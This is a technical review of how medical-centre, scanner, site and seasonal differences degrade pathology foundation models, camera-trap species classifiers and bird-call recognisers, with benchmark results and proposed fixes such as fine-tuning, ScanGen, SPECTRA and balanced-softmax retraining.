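*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) introduced the original index, which divides the number of neighbours with the same tissue type by the number from the same hospital. Here that is 6/8 = 0.75. A value below 1 means that the hospital influences which tiles are close together more than the tissue type does. The index has no upper limit.

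The five tumour tiles from hospital A count in both halves of that ratio, although they could be close for either reason. The current index, which comes from a benchmark called PathoROB, leaves them out, along with the normal tile from elsewhere:

RI = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours with the same tissue type from other hospitals, and OS counts neighbours with another tissue type from the same hospital. In the example it is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. It runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two influences balance. Both indices add up the counts over all tiles before dividing.

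The two scales are easy to confuse. A score of 0.9 is slightly bad on the original index and very good on the current one.

### Look-alikes from the same hospital

De Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models on 2,000 tiles from a public cancer archive, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1 on the original index, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings identified a tile's medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and its cancer type with 83.0% accuracy.

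To see how this leads to wrong answers, they classified each tile by a vote among its nearest neighbours and, for every error, checked which centre the neighbours that voted for the wrong cancer came from. They used only breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides, so by chance about 20% of those neighbours should have come from the tile's own centre. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. If the embeddings put a colon tile from one centre among breast tiles from the same centre, the vote labels it breast cancer. All ten models showed this effect to different degrees.

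A nearest-neighbour classifier uses every number in the embedding at full weight, including those that vary with the hospital. A trained classifier can learn to ignore some of those numbers, so it may make fewer of these errors, provided that the hospital does not help predict the label in its training data.

### PathoROB and the limits of correction

PathoROB (2026) extended the test to 20 models, 34 medical centres and about 100,000 tiles. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed PathoROB with the company Aignostics and others, reports that the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it had associated the tile's hospital with healthy tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports scores ranging from 0.463 to 0.877 on the current index.

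These averages hide large differences between datasets. Phikon-v2 averages 0.47, but it scores 0.77 on tissue from the oesophagus and 0.02 on the Camelyon lymph nodes. Grisi and colleagues' results on the Camelyon tiles show how little a model's skill at finding tumour reveals about its index:

| Model | Accuracy for tumour | Accuracy for hospital | Robustness Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 |
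| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.11 |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 |
| DINOv2-B (ordinary photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 |

DINOv2-B, which was not trained specifically on tissue, scored higher on the index than 12 of the 20 pathology models. Pretraining on slides had made those models better at recognising both tumour and the hospital each slide came from.

More training data seems to help. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of data and robustness in PathoROB. But the relationship is loose. HERO, which Li and colleagues trained on about 575,000 slides chosen so that common tissue patterns did not crowd out rare ones, averaged 0.892, while Virchow2, trained on 3.1 million slides, averaged 0.861.

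The PathoROB team also tried to repair existing models without retraining them, by normalising the stain in the images and applying batch correction to the embeddings. ComBat, a common batch correction method, shifts and rescales each number in the embeddings so that its average and spread match across hospitals. BIFOLD reports that such repairs substantially reduced the risk of errors caused by the hospital but did not remove it. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, performance still dropped between centres even when stain normalisation and batch correction were combined.

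*Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* notes that technical and biological differences are hard to separate, so batch correction, like stain normalisation, can remove real differences between patients. The batch-correction method ComBat also adjusts each feature more or less on its own, so information about the hospital can remain in combinations of features.

### Lung, prostate and skin

Slides from different hospitals differ for several reasons, one of which is the scanner. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) isolated the scanner's effect by digitising the same 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners. Their classifiers predicted from each slide whether the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. Because the tissue was identical, a perfectly robust classifier would have given the same output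 for all six scans of a specimen.

They measured disagreement by dividing the standard deviation of the six outputs for each specimen by the size of their average, then averaging over the specimens. With ordinary training, this gave values between 0.32 and 0.45 for the five foundation models they tested. The measure exaggerates disagreement on uncertain cases because the outputs are log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance, and dividing by an average near 0 gives a very large number. It is still useful for comparing two versions of a classifier on the same specimens, although a version whose outputs lie further from 0 scores lower for the same spread.

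Carloni and colleagues' repair, ScanGen, puts a small network between the foundation model and the classifier. During training, it pulls together the embeddings of one specimen from different scanners and pushes apart those of different specimens from one scanner. They trained it on 54 specimens and tested it on 224 others:

| Foundation model | Disagreement before | Disagreement with ScanGen | AUROC before | AUROC with ScanGen |
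|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.121 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.318 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.206 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.450 | 0.414 | 0.736 | 0.770 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.821 | 0.835 |

The gains in AUROC are small for a test of this size, but all five are in the same direction. Carloni and colleagues trained ScanGen on the same six scanners used in the test, which makes the task easier. When they trained it on only three, disagreement across all six still fell by 27%. Training on similar scanners added little, and pairs of Leica machines were often among the worst combinations.

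In prostate cancer, foundation models can record which slide an image came from. Ebbert and Della Corte selected nine biopsies from nine patients, all from one Dutch hospital, and tested how well seven foundation models could separate benign tissue from three growth patterns of cancer. The distinction between patterns 3 and 4 often decides whether a patient is monitored or treated. Accuracy was 72% to 80% when the classifier was trained and tested on tiles from the same slide, but 47% to 60% when it was trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth. Labelling every tile as pattern 4 would have been about 46% accurate.

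Part of that gap is unavoidable, since neighbouring tiles from one tumour resemble each other for biological reasons. More surprisingly, Virchow2, the most robust model on the original index, tied for the lowest accuracy on new slides. HistoEncoder, a much smaller model pretrained on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy, although the slide was also easiest to identify from its embeddings. Nine slides are too few to rank models reliably, but the result is a reason not to choose a model by its robustness score alone.

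The evidence from skin cancer is a little more favourable to robustness scores. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) tested eight foundation models on 621 slides of six skin tumour types from hospitals in Valencia and Granada, which had different scanners. Models that separated the two hospitals' slides more clearly tended to classify tumours less accurately. This separation accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy with a simple classifier that compares each slide with an average example of each tumour, and 35% with a classifier that learns which tiles matter.

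With eight models, either relationship could be due to chance. One model, PLIP, had the strongest hospital separation and the lowest accuracy, but it was trained on images posted on Twitter, which may explain both. The experiment's training data included slides from both hospitals, so it did not test the models on a new hospital.

### Fine-tuning the foundation models

ScanGen does not change the foundation model, so each team has to apply it separately for its own task. In 2026, several groups changed the foundation models themselves. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten models, which improved every one and raised their average on the current index from 0.72 to 0.87.

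Filiot and colleagues clustered Phikon-v2's embeddings of the Camelyon tiles without using labels, then compared the clusters with the hospital and with the diagnosis, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with the hospital fell from 0.46 before fine-tuning to 0.01 after it, and agreement with the diagnosis rose from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

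Filiot and colleagues also infer that batch correction is limited because removing scanner effects requires changes deep in the network. They followed the same tissue through the layers of H-optimus-0 and found that the fine-tuned version could match it across scanners about eight layers earlier than the original. Shifting the embeddings back may therefore not be enough, even though a change of scanner seems to move them all in roughly the same direction.

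Their paper does not describe the training method, however. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents an open alternative, SPECTRA. It uses a public collection in which 46 types of human tissue were stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines, giving 91 images with 16,278 matching locations. One training step works like this:

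1. Choose two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 locations in the tissue.
2. Take a tile from the first combination and compare its embedding with all 900 from the second.
3. Adjust the network so that the tile from the same location becomes the most similar.

All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so recognising these does not help to find the match. Only the tissue does. In its basic form, the quantity to minimise is

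loss = −log( exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ),

where s₊ is the similarity to the matching tile, the sum runs over all the candidates, and τ is 0.07. The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the correct match. If there were only one rival, with a similarity of 0.8 against 0.9 for the match, that share would be 81%. The small τ means that even modest differences in similarity count.

SPECTRA trains add-on weights amounting to less than 5% of the network, and the best versions appeared within 200 steps. Five of its seven foundation models are also among the ten that Filiot and colleagues used:

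| Foundation model | Index before | Index, Filiot and colleagues | Index, SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA's developers used the index to decide which version of each model to keep, so its scores on that index are somewhat inflated. Its results on other tests do not have this problem. Average AUROC over 38 slide-level tasks rose for all seven models, by 0.009 to 0.038. But on one set of tiles from the public cancer archive, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. Hospitals and cancer types are closely linked in that archive, so the models may have lost the ability to use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting cancer type. They may also have lost useful information about the tissue, and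 the experiments cannot distinguish the two.

### Whether a better index means better diagnosis

Filiot and colleagues caution that the index does not directly measure how well a diagnostic model performs under a shift. They also tested their models on 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations or survival. All ten models improved, and the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6. These gains did not closely follow the gains on the index. Phikon-v2 gained 0.34 on the index and 1.7 points on the tasks, while GenBio-PathFM gained 0.03 and 1.8 points. Before fine-tuning, GenBio-PathFM had the best index of the ten and the second-lowest slide-level average.

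As Li and colleagues note, benchmarks of this kind usually take their training and test slides from the same setting. These tasks show that fine-tuning did not damage the models in general use, but they are a poor test of the most important claim, which is about performance at hospitals absent from training.

Grisi and colleagues came closer to that question while developing an alternative to the index. The index ignores any tile that has no informative neighbours among its closest ones, and on Camelyon this excluded between 54% and 90% of the tiles, depending on the model. Their alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), gives every tile a score:

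margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

Here d_SO is the average distance to the five closest tiles with the same tissue type from other hospitals, and d_OS is the average distance to the five closest tiles with another tissue type from the same hospital. If d_SO is 0.30 and d_OS is 0.20, the margin is −0.2, and the tile is closer to different tissue from its own hospital than to the same tissue from other hospitals.

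The spread of these scores shows weaknesses that an average does not. On Camelyon, Virchow2 and another model, CONCH, had the same median margin of 0.20, but 13% of tiles had a margin of zero or below with Virchow2 and 23% did with CONCH. With Hibou-L, 99% of tiles did.

To test whether the margin predicts errors, Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were at first unrelated and then increasingly correlated. Foundation models with higher median margins lost less performance, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 on hospitals from the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones. The Robustness Index did about as well on the training hospitals, so the margin's main advantage is that it identifies vulnerable tiles. Both measures seem to predict how easily a classifier will learn a hospital shortcut, but a model with a poor index may still do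 well if the training data contain no such shortcut.

The link between a model's margin and the performance it loses to the shortcut is less certain for whole slides. Grisi and colleagues tested four models that produce one embedding per slide, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. Only PRISM had a positive median margin. MOOZY's median was slightly negative, yet it lost less performance to the shortcut than PRISM did, both at the training centres and elsewhere. The other two models lost more than PRISM and MOOZY at the training centres. All four medians were negative on a larger set of 3,000 biopsies, labelled with six grades of cancer instead of a coarser label.

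A more direct test would be to train a slide-level classifier on some hospitals, once with the original foundation model and once with the fine-tuned one, and compare the two at a hospital whose slides neither was trained on. The EGFR study comes closest, since its classifiers were trained to predict the mutation from public slides and Carloni and colleagues tested them on a separate collection. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) also reports that adding a similar penalty when training slide-level classifiers improved both accuracy and robustness, in experiments on 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients.

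Thresholds may also need adjusting for each scanner, as they did for mammography machines. The SPECTRA paper cites an experiment by Thiringer and colleagues in which the same slides, scanned on different machines, gave nearly the same AUROC but different calibration. Fine-tuning with SPECTRA made calibration worse on average for four of seven models, so a laboratory that switches to a fine-tuned version should check its thresholds again.

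## Camera-trap species classifiers at new sites and in later seasons

A camera-trap photo shows its site in the background, which is easier to see than the subtle traces a hospital leaves in a tissue slide. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) notes that one camera can take 10,000 images in a month, nearly all with the same trees and rocks behind the animals. Sorting these images by hand is slow, so ecologists use classifiers to identify the species.

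### Why a fixed camera misleads a classifier

A network can learn to identify species from the background, much as the X-ray networks relied on the hospital. If one camera photographs mostly deer at a waterhole and another mostly bobcats on a ridge, the network can be right most of the time by recognising the two places, but this doesn't work at a third camera. Changes in the mix of species also cause errors, since a species that was rare at the training cameras may be common at the next one.

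Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the damage with 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on ten of the cameras and tested it on those ten and on nine others. At the ten training cameras they used alternate days for training and testing, so the seasons matched. The table gives the share of animals that the network named wrongly:

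| Input to the network | Cameras seen in training | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole image, most confident answer in each burst of photos | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| Animal cropped out of the image | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped animal, most confident answer in each burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the higher error at new cameras. Cropping removes most of the background, and it cut the gap from 22 points to 11. Cropping also enlarges the animal, which probably accounts for some of that improvement. The network shrinks every input to 299 by 299 pixels, so a distant fox in a whole image is reduced to very few pixels. Even with crops, the error more than doubled at new cameras, so the background is not the only problem. Light, distance and camera angle also change how the animal itself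 looks.

Training on more photos from the same cameras hardly improved accuracy at new cameras, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the available image crops, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expected the accuracy gap between familiar and new cameras to narrow with many more.

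The training set of iWildCam, a dataset in WILDS, contains 129,809 images from 243 cameras around the world, according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), and its main test set comes from 48 other cameras. Koh and colleagues found that a network with standard training had a macro F1 of 47.0 on new photos from the training cameras and 31.0 at new cameras, so training on hundreds of cameras did not close the gap. The score is low even at the training cameras because macro F1 gives the rarest of the 182 species as much weight as the most common.

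### Finding the animal first, then naming it

Detecting animals transfers to new cameras much better than identifying their species. Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal, and scored them by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more animals with fewer false alarms. One detector scored 77.1% at the training cameras and 70.2% at new ones. When they judged each burst of photos as a whole, it scored 84.8% at the training cameras and 84.1% at new ones.

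A two-step design takes advantage of this. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed using one general animal detector everywhere and training only the species classifier on a smaller set of labelled images from the new region. The detector, MegaDetector, is now the standard starting point. It discards pictures in which it finds nothing and passes a crop of each animal to the classifier. (Another way to weaken the link between species and background is copy-paste augmentation, which pastes animals onto other cameras' backgrounds during training.)

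*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compares the two-step design with detectors that find and name animals in a single step. The test images came from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, and Fergus's own models had not been trained on any images from the same datasets. The two single-step detectors and the regional classifier in the first row were trained on the same regional dataset.

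| System | Animal found | Correct species |
|---|---|---|
| MegaDetector and regional classifier | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| SpeciesNet | 97.7% | 53.0% |
| YOLOv10x, single step | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x, single step | 75.5% | 54.7% |

The single-step detectors missed the animal in about a quarter of the images. SpeciesNet, Google's global classifier with more than 2,000 labels, also uses MegaDetector and rarely missed an animal, but it named a species in only 57% of images. When it did, it was right 93.6% of the time. In another 32% of images, it gave a correct but coarser label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. A coarser label is sensible when the model is uncertain, but it doesn't help a ranger who wants buffalo alerts. Fergus developed both the regional system and the single-step detectors, so an independent test would be more convincing. Every test image contained an animal, so the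 comparison does not measure false alarms on empty images.

Those false alarms are a weakness of the two-step design. *Standing on Open Shoulders*, also by Fergus, tested a British classifier behind MegaDetector on 2,857 empty pictures, and 848 of them came out with an animal's name, most often "cat". A newer classifier gave names to exactly the same 848. The detector had already drawn a box in each picture, and neither classifier could answer "empty". (A check of 48 of these pictures found an overlooked animal in at least five, so the true number of false alarms is somewhat lower.)

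*Standing on Open Shoulders* cites an evaluation, to which Fergus contributed, that tested these platforms on users' own data. The platforms correctly identified only a low to moderate share of each species' images, and the evaluation concluded that most users would still need to review the predictions.

### The same camera a month later

Ecologists often leave a camera in place for months or years, so a classifier also has to work on images from later seasons. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) built the StreamTrap benchmark from 546 cameras, each with more than 1,000 usable images over at least six months. They divided each camera's images into periods of about 30 days.

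The first test used BioCLIP 2, a foundation model for biology that can name a species from its text label without training at the site. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at 162. These figures average accuracy over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. The conditions were also favourable, because BioCLIP 2 received a list of the species expected at each camera and the benchmark included only images with a single species and a high-confidence MegaDetector box.

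The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on labelled images from the site. Jeon and colleagues tried this at 20 cameras with a wide range of initial scores. After each period they retrained BioCLIP 2 on everything the camera had recorded so far, then tested it on the next period. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%, and the retrained model did worse than the original at all 20 cameras. A better recipe raised the average to 82.2%. Four of the cameras show how much the results varied:

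| Camera | No local training | Naive retraining | Better recipe | Better recipe, images from all periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 97.7% | 73.6% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| C5 | 86.1% | 46.7% | 79.4% | 87.8% |
| C16 | 66.0% | 11.4% | 76.6% | 83.9% |
| C20 | 55.8% | 45.7% | 82.6% | 93.4% |
| Average of all 20 | 75.8% | 53.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% |

The last column is an upper bound, since no one can train on images from the future.

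### Why retraining failed

One cause is that a single camera records very few images of most species. On average, the two most common classes make up about 71% of a camera's images, with roughly 4,500 images compared with 49 for the two rarest. A network trained on such data learns to favour the common species and can lose the ability to recognise the others. The score weights every species equally, so these errors lower it sharply.

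The other cause is change over time. Leaves fall, snow arrives and animals migrate, so both the background and the mix of species differ from one period to the next. Jeon and colleagues measure the change in the mix as

shift = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σⱼ Σ_c |p_c,ⱼ − p_c,ⱼ₊₁|,

where n is the number of periods and p_c,ⱼ is the share of period j's images that show species c. If deer fall from 80% of the images to 30% and boar rise from 20% to 70%, the shift between those two periods is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The maximum is 2, when none of the species in one period appears in the next. Two example cameras had average shifts of 0.12 and 0.77.

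Jeon and colleagues isolated the effect of imbalance by training on images from all periods and testing on other images from the same periods, so the model had already seen every season. Naive retraining still did worse than the original BioCLIP 2 at 214 of the 546 cameras. Scarce, unbalanced data can therefore make a retrained model worse than the original even without a change of season.

### What the better recipe does

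The recipe combines a different loss with a gentler way of changing the network. The loss, balanced softmax, takes account of how many training images each species has:

loss = −log( n_y exp(s_y) / Σ_c n_c exp(s_c) ).

Here y is the correct species, s_c is the network's score for species c, and n_c is the number of training images of that species. Suppose the training set has 4,500 photos of deer and 50 of foxes, and the network gives a fox photo equal scores for both. The ordinary loss treats this as a 50% chance of a fox, for a loss of 0.69. Balanced softmax treats it as 50 in 4,550, or 1.1%, for a loss of 4.5. To reduce that loss, the network must score the fox well above the deer. It classifies new photos using the scores without the counts, which removes the advantage deer had from being more common in the training data. This also helps when the mix of species is about to change.

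The gentler method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. A 1,000-by-1,000 grid of weights has a million numbers, but LoRA can build a correction for it by multiplying a 1,000-by-8 grid by an 8-by-1,000 grid, which together have only 16,000. Because training adjusts so few numbers, the network is less likely to lose what it learned from millions of other images.

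In a test on 20 cameras with training images from all periods, each of the two parts alone improved on naive retraining by less than one point, but using both gave a large improvement. Across all 546 cameras, training on all periods beat the original model at 332 cameras without the two parts and at 474 with both.

The gain varies more between cameras in the realistic test, where the model has to predict the next period. At the ten cameras where BioCLIP 2 had done best without training, the recipe made no difference on average and lowered accuracy at four. At the other ten, it raised accuracy by nearly 13 points. Local training is therefore most worthwhile where the original model does poorly.

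Jeon and colleagues also tested three corrections that can follow retraining. Logit calibration adds a fixed bonus to the scores of species that were rare or absent in the recent training images. Weight interpolation takes a weighted average of the original and retrained networks' weights. Interval model selection reuses an earlier version of the model, which could help if this winter looks more like last winter than like autumn. All three can raise accuracy, but Jeon and colleagues used the test results to choose the best settings, or the best earlier model, for each camera. An ecologist would have to choose without seeing the next period, so the real gains would be smaller. The 82.2% includes none of these corrections.

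A model that stops training on a site's images too early can do worse there later than a model with no local training. At eight cameras with more than a year of images, a model whose local training stopped after the first quarter of the periods scored 73.1% on later ones, compared with 76.2% for the model with none. A model whose local training stopped after three-quarters scored 82.7%, but it was tested on fewer remaining periods, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

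There is not yet a reliable way to tell in advance which cameras need a retrained classifier. BioCLIP 2's confidence was only moderately related to its accuracy at a site, and simple rules for deciding whether to retrain after a given period did about as well as guessing. For now, ecologists have to label a sample of images from each camera to find out.

### Retraining for a whole region

A regional team can pool images from many cameras, which gives it more examples of each species. *Standing on Open Shoulders* describes a British version of DeepFaune, a European classifier from a consortium of more than 50 French partners. Fergus retrained it on 42,719 crops of British animals and tested it on 20,212 photos from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project. The table scores the exact species, and then accepts the coarser groups that DeepFaune uses, such as "squirrel" for either red or grey:

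| Model | Exact species | Coarser groups accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK v1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% |

Training on British images mostly taught the model more specific names for animals. It did not improve the model's ability to recognise them, since the European original is at least as accurate when scored using its own labels. Version 1.3 used the same British images as version 1.2 but started from a newer DeepFaune model, so its improvement came from the DeepFaune developers' work.

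Species names matter in Britain because the law protects red squirrels and treats grey ones as invasive. Training the classifier to assign them took surprisingly little data. With a tenth of the crops, about 150 per class, its accuracy on the MammalWeb photos was 88.7%, compared with 87.9% for the full set. Both figures are averages over three training runs, and the difference is within the variation between runs. This matches the 2018 finding that more images from the same places add little.

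Fergus found exact copies of 1,039 test images in the archive that supplied the training data and removed every photo sequence that contained one. Other photos from the same contributors may still show backgrounds that appear in the training data. On 1,850 photos from contributors with no such overlap, the British models scored about 90% and did not differ significantly from the original DeepFaune, so shared sites do not seem to have inflated the result.

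Classifiers may still misidentify rare species at new sites. The British model separated red and grey squirrels almost perfectly on held-out images from its training archive. MammalWeb supplied only three photos of red squirrels, all from one sequence, and both versions of the model labelled all three as grey. Three photos are too few to estimate an error rate, but anyone using the model to control a trap that acts on the label "grey squirrel" would need much better evidence than the original test.

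### Another continent, and Japan at night

Moving a classifier to another continent changes both the species and the scenery. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) had already made this combination of changes the subject of a competition. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) added small trainable layers to CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, and trained those layers on photos from the Serengeti. Accuracy was 84.8% on other Serengeti photos and 16.2% on photos from Beery and colleagues' new-camera test set in the American Southwest.

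That 69-point drop overstates the effect of the scenery, because the two tests have different lists of species. CLIP scored 34.7% on the same American photos without any African training, so training on Serengeti images lowered its score there by about 18 points. A method from Santamaria and colleagues that also uses written descriptions of the animals scored 40.0%, only slightly above the 37.6% its base model scored without further training. Training on local images helped far more. WildCLIP, another adaptation of CLIP, scored 84.5% at the new American cameras after training on about 12,000 images from other cameras in the same region.

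Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SATOYAMACT*, collected 12,642 cropped images of animals from three farming and forest regions in Japan, 76% of them in black-and-white infrared. They trained on two regions and tested on the third. A simple classifier using BioCLIP features was 83.9% accurate when tested on Mie, 81.6% on Shizuoka and 59.3% on Wakayama. With a stronger foundation model, DINOv2, accuracy in Wakayama rose to 80.3%, still about 16 points below the other two regions. Domain generalisation methods, including CORAL and Group DRO, did not remove the gap.

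Inoshita and colleagues attribute the gap to a shift between regions, but Wakayama's images may be harder to classify. They trained the BioCLIP classifier on all but one of the Wakayama camera positions and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was between 47% and 66% at the five positions on land with enough species for a reliable comparison. Even with training data from the same region, accuracy was far below the level in Mie or Shizuoka, although the Wakayama training sets were smaller. Accuracy was lowest at the camera in a field, where two human experts also agreed least about the labels. All three regions have many night images, so the regional gap alone does not show that infrared caused it.

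Sending uncertain images to a person reduces errors. The Wakayama classifier's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 81.5% when it classified only the half of the images it was most confident about. Some errors would still get through, because it misclassified some hares and wild boar as sika deer with at least 97% confidence.

### From wrong labels to wrong estimates

Ecologists use the labels to estimate quantities such as occupancy, the share of sites where a species is present. Even a very low error rate can distort occupancy estimates. Suppose 100 cameras each take 1,000 photos, and a rare cat lives at 20 of the sites. A classifier finds the cat at all 20 but mislabels one in every 1,000 photos of other animals as the cat. At a site without the cat, the chance of at least one false sighting is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. About 51 of the 80 sites without the cat would seem to have it, and estimated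 occupancy would be 71% instead of 20%. Real errors tend to cluster at particular cameras, so fewer sites would be affected, but those sites might have repeated false sightings.

Standard occupancy models use repeated visits to allow for animals the survey missed, but they assume every recorded sighting is real, so false sightings are usually the more serious problem. Direct evidence on the size of the effect is limited. Bevan and colleagues (2024), cited by Jeon and colleagues, found that the quality and quantity of a classifier's training data affect the later ecological analysis.

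The British test shows how wrong a species list could be. The MammalWeb photos contained no fallow deer, yet DeepFaune-UK v1.2 labelled 407 photos of roe deer and 99 empty photos as fallow deer. It also labelled 91 photos as muntjac, a small invasive deer, and all 91 labels were wrong. A person could check those photos in a few minutes and remove the false sightings, but would still miss the three photos that did show a muntjac, because the classifier had labelled them as something else. Version 1.3 was more accurate overall but produced 242 false muntjac labels.

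## Bird-call recognisers on field recordings

Ecologists also monitor birds by sound, with microphones that record unattended for weeks or months. Software that names the species in these recordings is less accurate at new microphones, just as image classifiers are at new cameras. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called BirdCalls for *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), using 4,897 five-second clips that each contain at most one of 31 species. A network trained in the standard way on clips from nine microphones had a macro F1 of 70.0 on other clips from those microphones and 27.8 on clips from three new ones.

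Gao and colleagues trained a second network on 365 clips from the new microphones, and it scored 51.9 on other clips from them. A network trained on the original nine microphones scored 23.9 on the same clips, so its low score was not simply due to harder clips. The shift lowered the score by about 28 points, and probably more, since the second network had only about a sixth as many training clips. Some of the loss comes from a change of species, because the microphones were in the north-eastern United States, the Amazon basin and Hawai'i, which have few birds in common. Pasting calls onto background noise from the same region raised the score at new microphones to 37.8.

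All 12 of these microphones were unattended. Most recognisers are trained on clips from people who pointed a microphone at a bird, so using them on unattended recordings adds a further shift.

### From aimed recordings to unattended microphones

The main source of training clips is Xeno-Canto, a website where volunteers upload bird recordings. A volunteer usually aims the microphone at one bird, so its call is loud and clear. An unattended microphone picks up sound from every direction, including distant birds, several species at once, wind and insects. Chasmai, Dumoulin and Hamer (2026) note in *MetaPerch* that volunteer recordings also cluster around places where people live and favour popular species.

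It also records long stretches without any given species. *BirdSet*, a benchmark described below, includes recordings from New York State with 50,760 annotated calls of 81 species in 205,200 five-second segments. The average species therefore calls about once in every 330 segments. At that prevalence, a recogniser with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right in only about 22% of its detections.

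Most recognisers turn sound into a picture called a spectrogram and then use an image network. Google's Perch 2.0, which van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Perch 2.0*, works like this:

1. Take five seconds of sound, stored as 160,000 numbers.
2. Cut it into overlapping slices of 20 milliseconds, with a new slice every 10 milliseconds.
3. Measure the loudness of each slice in 128 frequency bands between 60 and 16,000 hertz, and take the logarithm.
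4. Arrange the results as a picture with 500 columns for time and 128 rows for frequency.
5. Run an image network on the picture to get a score for each of 14,597 species, most of them birds.

The change of microphone affects this picture. A distant call is fainter but the background noise is just as loud, so the weakest parts of the call disappear into the noise. High frequencies fade fastest, so the top of the call tends to disappear first. A network could easily learn to ignore a uniform drop in volume, because the logarithm would lower every pixel by the same amount. Insects can add bright bands near the top of the picture, and wind mostly fills the bottom rows. Overlapping calls leave patterns on top of each other, while a training label often names only one bird. The label also applies to the whole recording, so a five-second training clip may not contain the named bird.

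In *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance*, Gharibyan and Krishnamachari (2026) played calls of 20 species through a loudspeaker to measure how distance affects BirdNET, a free recogniser that covers more than 6,000 species and is widely used in ecology. The calls lost some of their high frequencies even at short range, but BirdNET still named at least 19 of the 20 species correctly at up to 24 feet (7 metres). At 48 feet it named 16, or 18 when it also received the location. These distances are a poor guide to BirdNET's range for wild birds, because the loudspeaker was fairly quiet and only one species played at a time. Gharibyan and Krishnamachari cite an earlier playback test by Pérez-Granados with three species, in which BirdNET's average sensitivity was 92.2% at up to 50 metres and 34.9% beyond that.

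### BIRB and BirdSet

Two benchmarks measure the whole change from aimed recordings to unattended ones. Hamer, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *BIRB*, trained networks on Xeno-Canto and then used them as search engines. Given a few example clips of a species, the network ranks all the clips in a collection by how similar they are. The table shows average AUROCs with 16 examples per species, for a smaller and a larger version of the same network:

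| Region | Xeno-Canto clips, smaller | Field recordings, smaller | Xeno-Canto clips, larger | Field recordings, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Hawai'i | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The AUROC fell by 0.11 to 0.18, even though the species are the same in both kinds of recording. The larger network did slightly worse everywhere. The test was demanding because Hamer and colleagues had removed the species of Hawai'i, Colombia and Costa Rica from the training data and kept only ten recordings of each New York species.

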